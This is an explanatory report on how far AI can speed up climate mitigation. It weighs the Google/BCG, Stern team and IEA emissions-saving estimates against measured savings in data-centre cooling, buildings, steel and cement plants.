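# What the evidence says about AI speeding up climate mitigation technology

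## How emissions fall and where AI can play a part

Climate change mitigation means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. It is distinct from adaptation, which means coping with a warmer climate. Technology companies, some economists and some officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up mitigation by finding better battery materials, running electricity grids more efficiently, steering fusion experiments and forecasting wind and sunshine. Critics say the evidence is thin and AI itself uses a great deal of electricity. Judging these claims requires some background on emissions and how new technology spreads, as well as a clear definition of what it means for a tool to have "saved" a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2).

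### Where emissions come from

The world emitted between 55 and 61 GtCO2e in 2025, meaning billions of tonnes of greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The EU's EDGAR database puts the total at 55 GtCO2e, up 0.9% on 2024, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) puts it at 58.4 GtCO2e, a very slight fall, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Climate TRACE, an independent monitoring group, puts it at 60.63 GtCO2e, up 0.5%, according to Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025*. The highest and lowest totals are more than 5 Gt apart, and the inventories differ on whether emissions rose or fell. A saving of a few hundred million tonnes would be a major success for any AI tool but would not show up in these totals, so someone has to measure it at the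 plant or building where it happens.

CO2, mostly from burning fossil fuels, accounts for 73.8% of greenhouse gas emissions in the EDGAR data. Methane adds 17.6%, nitrous oxide 5.3%, and the fluorinated gases in refrigerators and air conditioners 3.3%. Power generation is the largest sector, at nearly 30%, and the only one whose emissions fell in 2025, by 51 million tonnes (Mt). Agriculture causes about a tenth of emissions. Climate TRACE (2026) estimated its emissions at 506 Mt for June 2026, compared with about 5,000 Mt for all sectors in an average month.

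A sector's share of emissions depends on which emissions are assigned to it. Climate TRACE puts buildings at 251 Mt for the same month, or about 5% of the world total, while Outlook Business reports a UNEP figure of 37% of carbon emissions for buildings and construction. Both can be right. The smaller figure covers the fuel buildings burn on site, in a month when the Northern Hemisphere needs little heating. The larger one adds the electricity they use and the cement and steel that go into them. A program that cuts an office's electricity use therefore lowers "power" emissions in one system and "buildings" emissions in the other, and anyone who adds up savings by sector can easily count the same cut twice.

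### How emissions fall

Most plans begin with cleaner electricity, because many other emissions cuts depend on it. *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (Mobir, Movalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that wind, solar and other renewable plants made up 86% of the power capacity the world added in 2025. The next step is electrification, which moves cars, heating and factory processes from fuel to electricity. One in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric.

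Efficiency means getting the same service from less energy. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), the energy needed for each unit of world output is falling by about 3% a year, but governments' pledge to double the rate of improvement requires 4%. Some emissions do not come from energy use. A cement kiln releases CO2 from limestone whatever fuel heats it, and a blast furnace uses coal to remove the oxygen from iron ore. To cut these emissions, producers need new processes or equipment that captures the CO2.

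The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a coalition of energy companies and other organisations, estimates that clean electrification is rapidly addressing about 60% of world emissions, mainly from power and road transport, at little or no extra cost. Progress is slower on the other 40%, from aviation, shipping, heavy industry and agriculture, because the alternatives cost more or have barely reached commercial scale. The commission also lists four measures that the world has largely neglected: reducing coal use, cutting methane emissions, curbing deforestation and removing CO2 from the air.

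### Where the world stands

World CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly scenario study, which Evans (2026), in *IEA*, summarised for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, by the IEA's numbers. CO2 accumulates, so the planet keeps warming after emissions peak, until net emissions are close to zero. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades before coming back down by 2100.

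If fossil CO2 emissions are peaking, war is a large part of the reason. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, expects CO2 from fossil fuels and cement to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 Gt, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes most of the decline to the oil shock that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Meanwhile, peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia are pushing up emissions from land use, so total CO2 is heading for a record 43.3 Gt. The same research team calculates that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, which is not enough for a sustained decline.

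Even if governments carry out their national pledges in full, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP's path with the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C requires a 45% cut. Based on UNEP's emissions total of 58.4 GtCO2e, the gap is roughly 17.5 to 20 GtCO2e a year by 2035, which provides a scale for judging claims about what AI could contribute.

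### From discovery to mass deployment

The Energy Transitions Commission describes the transition as "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". This holds better for power and cars than for steel or aviation fuel, and the stages that energy technologies pass through explain why. The durations below are rules of thumb, because they vary widely between technologies and the stages overlap.

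| Stage | What happens | Rough duration | Lithium-ion batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers find a material or principle and show that it works on a laboratory bench | 2–10 years | 1980–85: electrode material, then a working prototype |
| Pilot plant | Engineers make the product in small continuous runs and hunt for faults | 2–5 years | Late 1980s: development in Japan |
| First commercial plant | Investors pay for a full-size plant, which has to sell its output | 3–7 years | 1991: first cells on sale |
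| Mass deployment | Factories multiply, costs fall, and buyers replace old equipment | 20–30 years or more | 1990s to the present |

Lithium-ion batteries took five years to go from a working electrode to a prototype, and it was another 40 years before electric cars reached a quarter of new sales. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford showed that lithium cobalt oxide makes a good positive electrode. Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, paired it with a carbon-based negative electrode and had a safe prototype by 1985. Sony began selling cells for video cameras in 1991. Nissan launched the Leaf, an early mass-market electric car, in 2010, and electric cars reached a quarter of new sales in 2025. If a tool had halved the five years between electrode and prototype, electric cars might have arrived two or three years sooner, provided nothing else held them up.

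Technologies also develop further as they are deployed. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper each year since 2010, according to the commission. Lower prices lead to more installations, which give manufacturers the volume and experience to lower prices again. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this feedback loop. A technology does not benefit from it before its first commercial plant.

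### Two kinds of AI

AI here means software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Task-specific AI does one job. A wind power model, for example, learns from years of weather records and a wind farm's past output to estimate tomorrow's electricity from tomorrow's weather forecast. Many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop. Some critics call task-specific AI "traditional AI".

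General-purpose AI means large models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the agents built on them, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. These models learn from vast amounts of text, images and computer code, can work on almost any subject, and need large data centres. The boundary between them and specialised AI such as wind forecasters is blurred, because an agent can write and train a forecaster. Even so, it is a mistake to attribute a wind forecaster's emissions savings to chatbots, or the chatbots' electricity use to the forecaster.

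AI has a fairly small number of uses in mitigation, at different stages. In the laboratory, it can suggest which experiment to run next or replace a slow physical simulation with a fast approximation. Once equipment is running, it can forecast supply and demand, adjust controls and detect machines that are about to fail. It can also process satellite images and documents in bulk, which helps with tracking deforestation or planning new infrastructure. Several of these capabilities are equally useful for oil exploration.

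### Three kinds of effect

Researchers commonly sort AI's effects on emissions into three kinds, a division that Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, adopt from an earlier review. Computing emissions come from the electricity that AI uses and from making the chips and buildings. Application effects are the direct results of using a tool, such as a cooling system that draws less power. Economy-wide change covers everything that follows at one remove: cheaper services that people then use more, faster growth, new habits, and technologies that win or lose a market. Put together:

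net effect = computing emissions − savings from applications + economy-wide change

A positive result means that AI raises emissions. The savings term is a net figure, because applications that help extract more oil reduce it. The economy-wide term can be positive or negative.

Ye and colleagues estimate all three terms with an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. In the milder of their two futures, with weak climate policy, computing adds 9.9 GtCO2 a year by 2100 and a larger economy adds 12.8. The net increase is 14.4 GtCO2, which implies that applications save about 8.3. These are model outputs for a distant year and depend heavily on assumptions about growth, but they show how much the third term, the larger economy, can matter. Without it, the net increase would be about 1.6 GtCO2, a ninth of the full figure. *Green and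 intelligent* (2025) compares only the first two terms, and so in effect sets the third at zero. It weighs possible savings in power, food and mobility, which cause nearly half of world emissions, against the extra emissions from data centres.

The three terms also differ in how reliably they can be estimated. Operators can meter a data centre's electricity, although companies publish few details of how much AI uses. Estimating the savings from AI applications requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Estimates of economy-wide change, which may well be the largest of the three, come almost entirely from models.

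### Evidence and baselines

Suppose a company sells an AI program that controls the cooling of office buildings. Its first evidence will probably come from running the program on a computer model of a building. This is cheap and quick, but the model leaves out sensor failures and people opening windows. The next step is a laboratory test with real fans and chillers. In a field trial, the program then runs one or a few occupied offices for a season, ideally switching on and off on alternate days so that engineers can compare results with and without it under similar conditions. The strongest evidence comes from measuring its performance in hundreds of ordinary buildings over several years, with bad sensors and caretakers who override the software.

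A demonstrated result is an effect measured in a laboratory, a field trial or normal operation, and it holds for the setting where it was measured. A projection estimates a future effect and depends on assumptions about adoption. Even if a good trial shows that one building used 10% less energy, the claim that the world's offices could do the same is a projection.

Even a careful measurement needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. Suppose the office in this invented example emitted 1,000 tonnes of CO2 in the year before the program arrived and 800 tonnes in the year after. Compared with the previous year, the saving is 200 tonnes. But emissions from an identical office next door, which didn't have the program, also fell to 900 tonnes because the summer was mild and the grid had become cleaner. Compared with that office, the saving is 100 tonnes,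 so using the previous year as the baseline doubles the claimed saving even though every meter reading is correct. A stricter baseline is what could have been achieved without AI. If a technician with a conventional controller could have cut the office's emissions to 850 tonnes, 50 tonnes of the saving required AI.

Real data can also show a saving while emissions rise. Between 2015 and 2024, the world's building floor area grew by 20% and emissions from running those buildings rose by 6.5%, according to UNEP figures reported by Outlook Business. That is a large saving compared with a world in which emissions grew in step with floor area, but it is still an increase from 2015.

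The global baseline changes over time. Mobir and colleagues define theirs as the path emissions will probably take without a major acceleration in policy, innovation or investment, and it already includes a great deal of new solar power and many electric cars. AI can be credited only with emissions cuts that go beyond that path or happen sooner. If an AI tool gets a wind farm onto the grid in 2027 instead of 2029, the tool's contribution is two years of the farm's clean output, not the full twenty-five years the turbines may run.

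## The optimistic case that AI will save far more emissions than it causes

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told journalists in London in June 2024 that data centres would add 6% to energy demand in the most extreme case, and that AI would "certainly" speed up a reduction of more than 6%. At a Washington conference that October, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, said that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

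Google's current executives make the case at greater length in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They write that AI's "environmental benefits will vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop and use it responsibly, though they add that success is not guaranteed. Like Gates, they point to data centres' small share of electricity use. The IEA projects that this share will be about 3% worldwide in 2030, and they argue that AI could save energy in the sectors that use the other 97%.

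The optimistic case is plausible because a cut of about 3% in all other electricity use would cancel out the data centres' entire share. To argue that AI can deliver such a cut, optimists mostly cite two estimates. Google and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that AI could cut world emissions by 5–10% by 2030. A team led by the economist Nicholas Stern estimated that it could cut 3.2–5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035. Several heads of AI laboratories expect larger cuts from AI that does the research itself, which neither estimate includes.

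### Where the 5–10% figure came from

Google announced the first estimate in November 2023, shortly before the UN climate conference. In *Accelerating climate action with AI*, Matias and Brandt (2023) wrote that a new report with BCG "shows" that AI could help cut emissions by 5–10% by 2030, as much as the European Union emits in a year. Brandt is Google's chief sustainability officer.

*Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) took the figure from a 2021 BCG article and described it as the effect of already proven uses of AI. Its definition of AI was broad enough to include the statistical methods that supermarkets use to manage stock.

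*Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, a 2021 article by Degot, Duranton and colleagues, derives the figures in one sentence. It says that in their "experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5–10%, which would come to 2.6–5.3 GtCO2e "if AI were applied to all emissions". The tonnages are 5% and 10% of a world total of 53 Gt. The article doesn't give the number of clients, the baseline, the kinds of emissions involved or a date for the cut. Its 2030 estimate covers only the extra revenue and lower costs that AI could bring companies, which it puts at $1.3–2.6 trillion. The 2023 report applied the 2030 date to the emissions cut as well.

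The article describes two clients, whose savings both fell short of the range. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, after installing AI controls to reduce waste and energy use. BCG said the company had already made good progress and had so far taken only some of the possible measures, and calculated that the steel industry could save 5–10%. A "major European oil and gas company" cut 1–1.5%, or 3,500–5,500 tonnes. Its total emissions would then be only about 360,000 tonnes, far too little for a major oil company, so the project probably covered a single site.

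Even if the typical client did save 5–10%, it would not follow that AI could cut world emissions by the same share. BCG's clients are large companies with plenty of sensors and data. World emissions also come from cattle, burning forests and household boilers, which a factory control system cannot reduce.

Google and BCG presented the range as cautious. Dannouni and colleagues pointed out that it covered AI only as it stood in 2023 and left out breakthroughs such as new battery materials or fusion power at scale. They cited a study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC that put the potential at 4%, below the bottom of BCG's range. They also cited a survey by Capgemini, another consultancy, in which executives whose companies already used AI for climate purposes expected it to cut emissions by 15.9% within three to five years, but expectations are weak evidence of what will happen.

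Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, traced the 5–10% figure to the 2021 article and called its basis "flimsy", according to *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof* (Taft, 2026). By then newspapers and academic papers had repeated the figure. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), an audit of 154 such claims, reports that Google was still using it in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the EU. Google replied that its estimates of emissions reductions rest on the best available science and that it has published its methods, according to the Guardian's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. That reply covered the company's estimates in general, and the published method for the 5–10% is the sentence about clients. The figure is best treated as a consultancy's impression of its own projects, and it tells us very little about the world in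 2030.

### What Google counts so far

Google also estimates the emissions its own products have already saved. Vahdat and colleagues report that five AI products helped other people and organisations avoid 26 Mt in 2024, more than twice Google's total emissions of 11.5 Mt. For 2025, Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) gives a figure of 41 Mt from nine products, including Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, Waymo's driverless taxis and a tool that maps the solar potential of rooftops. Part of the increase may come from counting more products.

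These are calculations that depend on the choice of baseline. The rooftop tool, for example, deserves credit only for panels that people would not have installed without it, and AI in a thermostat only for savings beyond those from a simple timer.

Google hopes to help others cut 1 Gt a year by 2030. The current figure is 41 Mt, about 4% of that goal, and it would have to grow by nearly 90% a year for five years to reach it. Google's own electricity use and emissions reached record levels in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

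### How Stern and his colleagues built their estimate

Google's 2026 paper, by Vahdat and colleagues, opens its discussion of emissions cuts with a different number, the 3.2–5.4 GtCO2e that Stern and seven co-authors published in *Green and intelligent*. Vahdat and colleagues call this "a 2025 study in Nature", but it appeared as a "Perspective" in *npj Climate Action*, a separate journal from the same publisher. *Green and intelligent* is still far more serious than BCG's sentence, because it sets out a chain of assumptions that a reader can examine one by one.

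The method is based on how new technologies spread. Sales are slow at first, then climb steeply, then level off as the market fills up, so a graph of market share over time is S-shaped. Stern and colleagues drew such a curve for each sector, using the history of similar technologies. They then rated each low-carbon product from −2 (dark red) to +2 (dark green) on three conditions that decide how far along the curve it gets: affordability (its cost compared with the alternatives), attractiveness (its performance and appeal) and accessibility (how easily people can get and use it). A weighted sum of the three ratings gives a "maturity score", and each score corresponds to a market share on the curve.

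As an invented example, suppose that affordability has a weight of 0.5, attractiveness 0.3 and accessibility 0.2, and that in 2035 a meat substitute is red on price (−1), yellow on taste (0) and green on availability (+1). Its score is −0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.3. If AI helps food scientists improve the taste to green, the score rises to 0. If AI also brings the price to yellow, the score rises to 0.5. The curve converts each score into a market share, and the extra market share is used to calculate the emissions avoided.

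The real weights came from a mathematical optimisation, after which expert opinion was used to choose the condition that matters most in each sector. For power, this was affordability. The 2035 ratings are assumptions about what AI will do, so converting a better taste rating into tonnes of CO2 with the curve isn't evidence that AI will improve the taste.

The team also estimated efficiency gains for power and cars, meaning more electricity from each wind turbine or solar panel and fewer kilometres driven.

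| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | GtCO2e a year in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasting and grid management raise the output of wind and solar plants | −1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better and cheaper alternative proteins win customers | −0.9 to −3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more rides; cheaper batteries and well-placed chargers sell more electric cars | −0.5 to −0.6 |
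| All three | | −3.2 to −5.4 |
| Data centres | All uses of AI, including those unrelated to climate | +0.4 to +1.6 |

Stern and colleagues measure the savings against a future in which governments keep their announced climate pledges. They calculate that AI would close 36% of the gap between that future and an ambitious pathway for the three sectors. The 36% is a share of this gap, although Joshi describes it as a reduction in global emissions.

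### How well the estimate holds up

The estimated savings depend mostly on assumptions about power and alternative proteins. Power accounts for more than half of the savings at the lower end of the range (1.8 of 3.2 Gt), and alternative proteins account for more than half at the upper end (3.0 of 5.4 Gt). Without the proteins, 2.3–2.4 Gt would remain, still more than the highest figure for data centres. Without the power savings as well, only 0.5–0.6 Gt would remain, which is within the range for data centres, so it would be unclear whether AI reduced emissions overall.

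Alternative proteins, such as plant-based burgers and milk, replace meat and dairy. In the business-as-usual case, they take 8–14% of the market by 2035. Their share rises to 18–33% if AI improves taste and texture, and to 27–50% in a "highly ambitious" case in which every category of product also becomes as cheap as the animal version. The 3.0 Gt figure requires them to reach 50%, or half the world's meat and dairy, by 2035. As evidence that AI can help, the article cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. Knowing a protein's shape helps food scientists, but it is still a long way from producing a cheese that people prefer to dairy cheese, and the article cites no product whose sales have risen because of AI.

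Co-author Mattia Romani summarised the work for the World Economic Forum in *What is AI's role in the climate transition*. He gave only the top of the range for the food saving, about 3 Gt a year, and put the total at "approximately 3-6 gigatonnes".

The power figure depends on the load factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Stern and colleagues assume that AI can raise the load factor of wind and solar plants by up to 20%, which would take a wind farm from 35% to 42%. Forecasting and grid management can raise output mainly by reducing the electricity a plant loses, especially when grid operators switch it off because the grid cannot take its power. To gain 20% this way, a plant must now be losing a sixth of its potential output. Some wind farms on crowded grids may lose that much, but the calculation requires gains on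 this scale across the world's wind and solar plants.

For the 20%, the article cites a 2023 item from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The reference gives the title as "Paper on WIND POWER Efficiency from AI" and names no authors or journal, which is too little to identify the work. NREL's published research on AI and wind power includes a similar figure, but for land use. *Artificial intelligence aided wind plant optimization*, published in 2024, models wake steering, in which operators turn the front turbines slightly so that their disturbed air misses the turbines behind. Across more than 6,800 possible US sites, wind farms designed around this technique would need 18% less land on average.

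NREL has also tested wake steering at a commercial wind farm. The results matched simulations in which existing farms gain 1–2% more electricity a year, according to the US Department of Energy's *Wake Steering Performance Evaluated at Scale* (2019). This is one technique among several and doesn't involve the grid, so it does not disprove the 20%. It does show the size of gain that engineers have found when they tested a control method on real turbines. If emissions savings shrink in proportion, a 2% gain for wind and solar would be worth about 0.2 Gt instead of 1.8. (The article also mentions a 20% gain that DeepMind claimed for its wind forecasts, but that number refers to the economic value of the electricity and not to the amount.)

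The estimate leaves out rebound effects, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes a service cheaper. This matters most for cars, where most of the saving comes from shared rides. Cheap, convenient shared cars could attract people who now take the bus or stay at home, which could increase the total distance driven. The estimate also leaves out AI's contribution to high-emission activities such as oil production.

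Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the estimate. The data are "not openly available due to reasons of sensitivity". Systemiq, the consultancy where most of the co-authors work, stores them, and other researchers have to request them from the corresponding author. Stern and colleagues criticise the earlier studies by Google and BCG and by Microsoft and PwC for not disclosing their full methods and for coming from companies that sell AI. They also describe those studies as based on economic modelling and surveys, although BCG drew on its experience with clients. In their acknowledgements, they thank Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google for their feedback. Manyika also co-wrote the Google paper that now relies on the estimate. None of this makes the estimate wrong, and the funding came from a British research council and two foundations. But the estimate is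 less independent of the AI industry than Google's use of it suggests.

However, the article probably overstates AI's own emissions. It assumes that data centres run on electricity as dirty as the world average, ignores the clean power their owners buy, and does not account for grids becoming cleaner after 2022. Its upper figure of 1.6 Gt is about three times the top of the IEA's range of 0.3–0.5 Gt for 2035, which Vahdat and colleagues cite.

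The co-authors think the savings could be larger, and Romani calls them "likely substantial underestimates". The three sectors cover only about half of world emissions, so any savings in steelmaking, aviation or heating buildings would be additional. Progress in one sector can also help another. For example, cheaper car batteries can store solar power. The calculation excludes any effect of AI on investment or climate policy, and it assumes AI in its current form. The point about missing sectors is sound, since BCG's steelmaker did save 3%. The other points are reasonable but unquantified, and they would have to be weighed against rebound effects, which the estimate also omits.

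In a statement from the London School of Economics (LSE), Stern warned that without active public policy, the commercial incentives to use AI in these ways may be weak. Companies can easily omit this condition when they quote the result. The 3.2–5.4 Gt is what AI might save if governments steer it towards the climate, not a forecast of where the market is heading.

### AI that does research

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do more for the climate than improve energy efficiency. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI will eventually make commonplace. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, gave a fuller argument. Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because millions of copies of a model more capable than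 a Nobel laureate could work in parallel. He did not estimate how much AI would speed up energy research, but he expected it to bring better clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, which would make cutting emissions far cheaper.

Emissions are hard to cut where the clean option costs more than the dirty one, as with steel, aviation fuel and fertiliser. Research lowers these costs, but skilled researchers are scarce and take decades to train. Optimists argue that if AI could do their work, the number of chips would be the main limit on research, and improvements that would have arrived in the 2050s could arrive in the 2030s. On this view, a single process that made clean steel the cheapest option would save more emissions than smarter routing and cooling combined, and it would spread without subsidies.

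AI has become much better at mathematics and theoretical science since Altman and Amodei wrote, so it is out of date to dismiss the argument on the grounds that AI cannot do real science.

Some energy research is mostly theory and calculation, such as simulating a plasma or working out the properties of a crystal. But much of it consists of making a material, exposing it to heat and corrosion for a year, and finding out why it cracked. Amodei accepted in general terms that experiments take time and that more intelligence helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck.

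Almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that were still at the prototype or demonstration stage in 2023, according to an IEA estimate that Stern and colleagues quote. Optimists tend to cite the IEA's numbers in support of their case, and this estimate does show how much innovation remains to be done. But it also implies that AI would have to speed up engineering and construction as well as science, because technologies with prototypes have already been discovered and now need cheaper designs, fewer faults and a first full-size plant.

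Timing also limits how much this argument can add to the estimates for 2030 and 2035. Based on the rough durations in the previous section, a material that AI discovers in 2027 would need five to twelve years in pilot and first commercial plants, and would enter mass deployment between 2032 and 2039. The large savings would come in the 2040s, after data centres have added their emissions, so Schmidt was right to call it a bet.

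The research argument supports building giant data centres better than the others do, because AI that carries out research across many fields needs them, while wind forecasting and factory controls do not. If that AI does produce cheap clean steel or a much better battery, its electricity use will have been worthwhile. Nobody has yet published an estimate as detailed as the one by Stern and his colleagues for the emissions such discoveries would save, and the 5–10% and 3.2–5.4 Gt figures do not include those savings.

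## The moderate case that existing AI tools could save a few per cent

The IEA expects less from AI than Google or Stern and his colleagues do. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency estimated that AI tools already in use could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 Gt in 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. That is nearly five times what all data centres would emit in the agency's central projection, and about three times what they would emit if AI grew much faster. But it would close only 7–8% of the 17.5–20 GtCO2e gap between national pledges and UNEP's path for 2035.

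The agency's analysts wrote in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that the fear that AI could greatly worsen climate change is overstated, and so is the hope that AI alone will solve it.

### How the IEA arrived at 1.4 Gt

For a scenario called the Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA collected real projects in which AI had saved energy and applied similar savings to the share of the world's factories, vehicles and buildings that could plausibly have the necessary sensors and software by 2035. It assumed that companies would overcome many of today's barriers, such as poor access to data, but that digital equipment would still be scarce in some regions. It left out rebound effects and AI tools that do not yet exist.

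The 1.4 Gt covers only the sectors that use energy, so any savings in power plants and oilfields would be extra. Savings from methane could be large, because fossil fuels release methane equivalent to about 4.2 Gt of CO2 a year. AI can spot leaks in satellite images, although someone still has to repair the leaks.

The agency has given two percentages for the same 1.4 Gt of CO2. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* quotes it as saying "around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035", while the chapter with the calculation gives around 4%. The safer figure is 4%, since 1.4 Gt is 3.7% of the 37.8 Gt the energy sector emitted in 2024.

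The IEA gives its most detailed savings figures in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh, and the world's final energy use, the energy that reaches consumers, is around 450 EJ a year.

| Sector | Gain where companies use AI | Saving in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry (steel, cement, chemicals, aluminium, paper) | 2–6% of energy use | About 3 EJ |
| Light industry (electronics, machinery, food and others) | Over 10% in high-tech factories, less elsewhere | Up to 5.2 EJ |
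| Road freight | 2–15% from better routes, 2–10% from smoother driving | Over 1.5 EJ |
| Cars and buses | Up to 20% for cars that coach the driver, 12–20% for public transport | Over 1.5 EJ |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | 5–12% per flight, up to 10% per voyage, up to 20% for rail | About 1.5 EJ |
| Buildings | Around 10% from better control of heating and cooling | About 1.1 EJ (over 300 TWh) |

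Across a whole sector the savings are smaller, because many vehicles and buildings will not have the technology. Road freight saves about 4% of its energy, and buildings save 5% of the electricity they use for heating and cooling. Light industry saves 8%, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. Industry and transport account for most of the avoided emissions. Two-thirds of industry's share comes from using less electricity, and two-thirds of transport's from road vehicles.

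### What the 2026 update added

In April 2026 the agency announced that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ by 2035, or 3% of final energy use. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Spencer and Singh, puts the figure at 13.5 EJ, roughly what Indonesia uses in a year. This is essentially the 2025 estimate in different units. The sector savings published in 2025 add up to 13.6 EJ (8 EJ for industry, 4.5 EJ for transport and 1.1 EJ for buildings), and Spencer and Singh refer readers to the 2025 report for the method. The update therefore does not independently support the 1.4 Gt estimate.

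The two figures also don't quite match. At today's average emissions per unit of final energy, saving 13.5 EJ would avoid about 1.1 Gt of CO2. To reach 1.4 Gt, the energy saved has to be dirtier than average, such as electricity from coal-fired grids. Coal power stations burn two or three units of energy for each unit of electricity they deliver. But as grids become cleaner, each kilowatt-hour a factory saves will avoid less CO2, so the CO2 saving is less certain than the energy saving.

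The IEA raised its projection for data centres and now expects their emissions to reach about 350 Mt in 2035, according to its summary of the update. The potential savings are four times that. Spencer and Singh point out that many commercial energy tools still use older kinds of machine learning, so the savings do not necessarily depend on the data centres.

### Measured savings in cooling and heating

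In the best-known measurement, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by 40%. Its engineers had trained neural networks on past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. They then measured a working data centre's efficiency with the recommended settings turned on and off. The graph they published showed a typical day of testing.

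The 40% applied only to cooling. DeepMind also reported a 15% cut in the site's overhead, meaning all the electricity that does not reach the computers. By the IEA's figures, the largest data centres used 0.14 kilowatt-hours of overhead in 2024 for every kilowatt-hour of computing. At such a site, a 15% cut in overhead would save just under 2% of the total electricity. For older company data centres, the overhead figure is 0.92 kilowatt-hours, so the same cut would save about 7%.

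In 2018 DeepMind reported that the system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, under human supervision. Savings rose from about 12% at first to about 30% after nine months, compared with the same equipment's past performance. The tool had therefore spread within the company that built it, which had excellent sensors, expert staff and a large electricity bill.

Ordinary buildings are a harder test. In 2022 Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google published a trial of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. They ran it at two commercial sites with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls. The researchers alternated between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, which served as the baseline. The AI saved about 9% of the cooling system's energy at one site and 13% at the other. Alternating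 gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but two sites are a small sample, and the results don't show whether the savings lasted after the experiments.

Newer cases in the IEA's collection are larger but less rigorous. A Swedish municipal company replaced the conventional controls in more than 600 schools with AI that uses nearly 10,000 sensors to choose new settings every 15 minutes. Electricity use fell by around 10%. This is the best sign that such savings can spread, because it covers so many buildings. An Indian office campus that was already highly efficient improved by a further 7%. The agency doesn't say how either owner corrected for weather or occupancy, or how long the savings lasted. The Swedish figure comes from an analysis co-written by Rémi Paccou of Schneider Electric, which sells building controls.

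Higher figures need more caution. The 23% saving in cooling energy at an office in Singapore is a model's estimate from a year of past data, not a measured reduction. A mountain hut in the Swiss Alps did save 30%, but it stands at 2,883 metres, so the result may not apply to most buildings.

Overall, these results support the IEA's assumption that a building with modern controls can save around 10%. The main limit on total savings is the number of such buildings. In advanced economies, more than half of commercial floor space has automated heating and cooling controls, but only a small share of homes do.

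### Factories

Heavy industry has also reported modest, believable savings. ArcelorMittal, the world's second-largest steelmaker, saved 3% at a plant in Luxembourg with software that tracks and adjusts energy use in real time. It estimates that the project will pay for itself in less than two years. The start-up CarbonRE, the engineering company ABB and Heidelberg Materials cut energy use by 2.2% and fuel costs by 4.1% at a cement plant in Czechia. Emissions at BCG's steelmaking client fell by a similar amount, 3%.

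All these results fall in the lower half of the IEA's range of 2–6%. The examples near the top are mostly targets or estimates, not measured savings. ArcelorMittal is aiming for about 5% at a plant in Belgium, and studies of paper mills in Canada and Morocco identified potential savings of more than 5%. The companies reported the steel and cement results themselves, and the IEA gives no multi-year follow-up for any of the plants.

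Alcemy, a German start-up, has the best record of adoption. Its software predicts the quality of cement, so producers can use less clinker, the ingredient that causes most of cement's emissions. More than 30 plants use the software, including over a third of those in Germany, and they have lowered the share of clinker by around 3.5% on average. By the IEA's rule of thumb, a typical plant that makes a million tonnes of cement a year would avoid at most 28,000 tonnes of CO2, so thirty such plants would save less than 1 Mt a year. That is real progress for a small company, but reaching 1,400 Mt would take more than 1,400 successes of this size.

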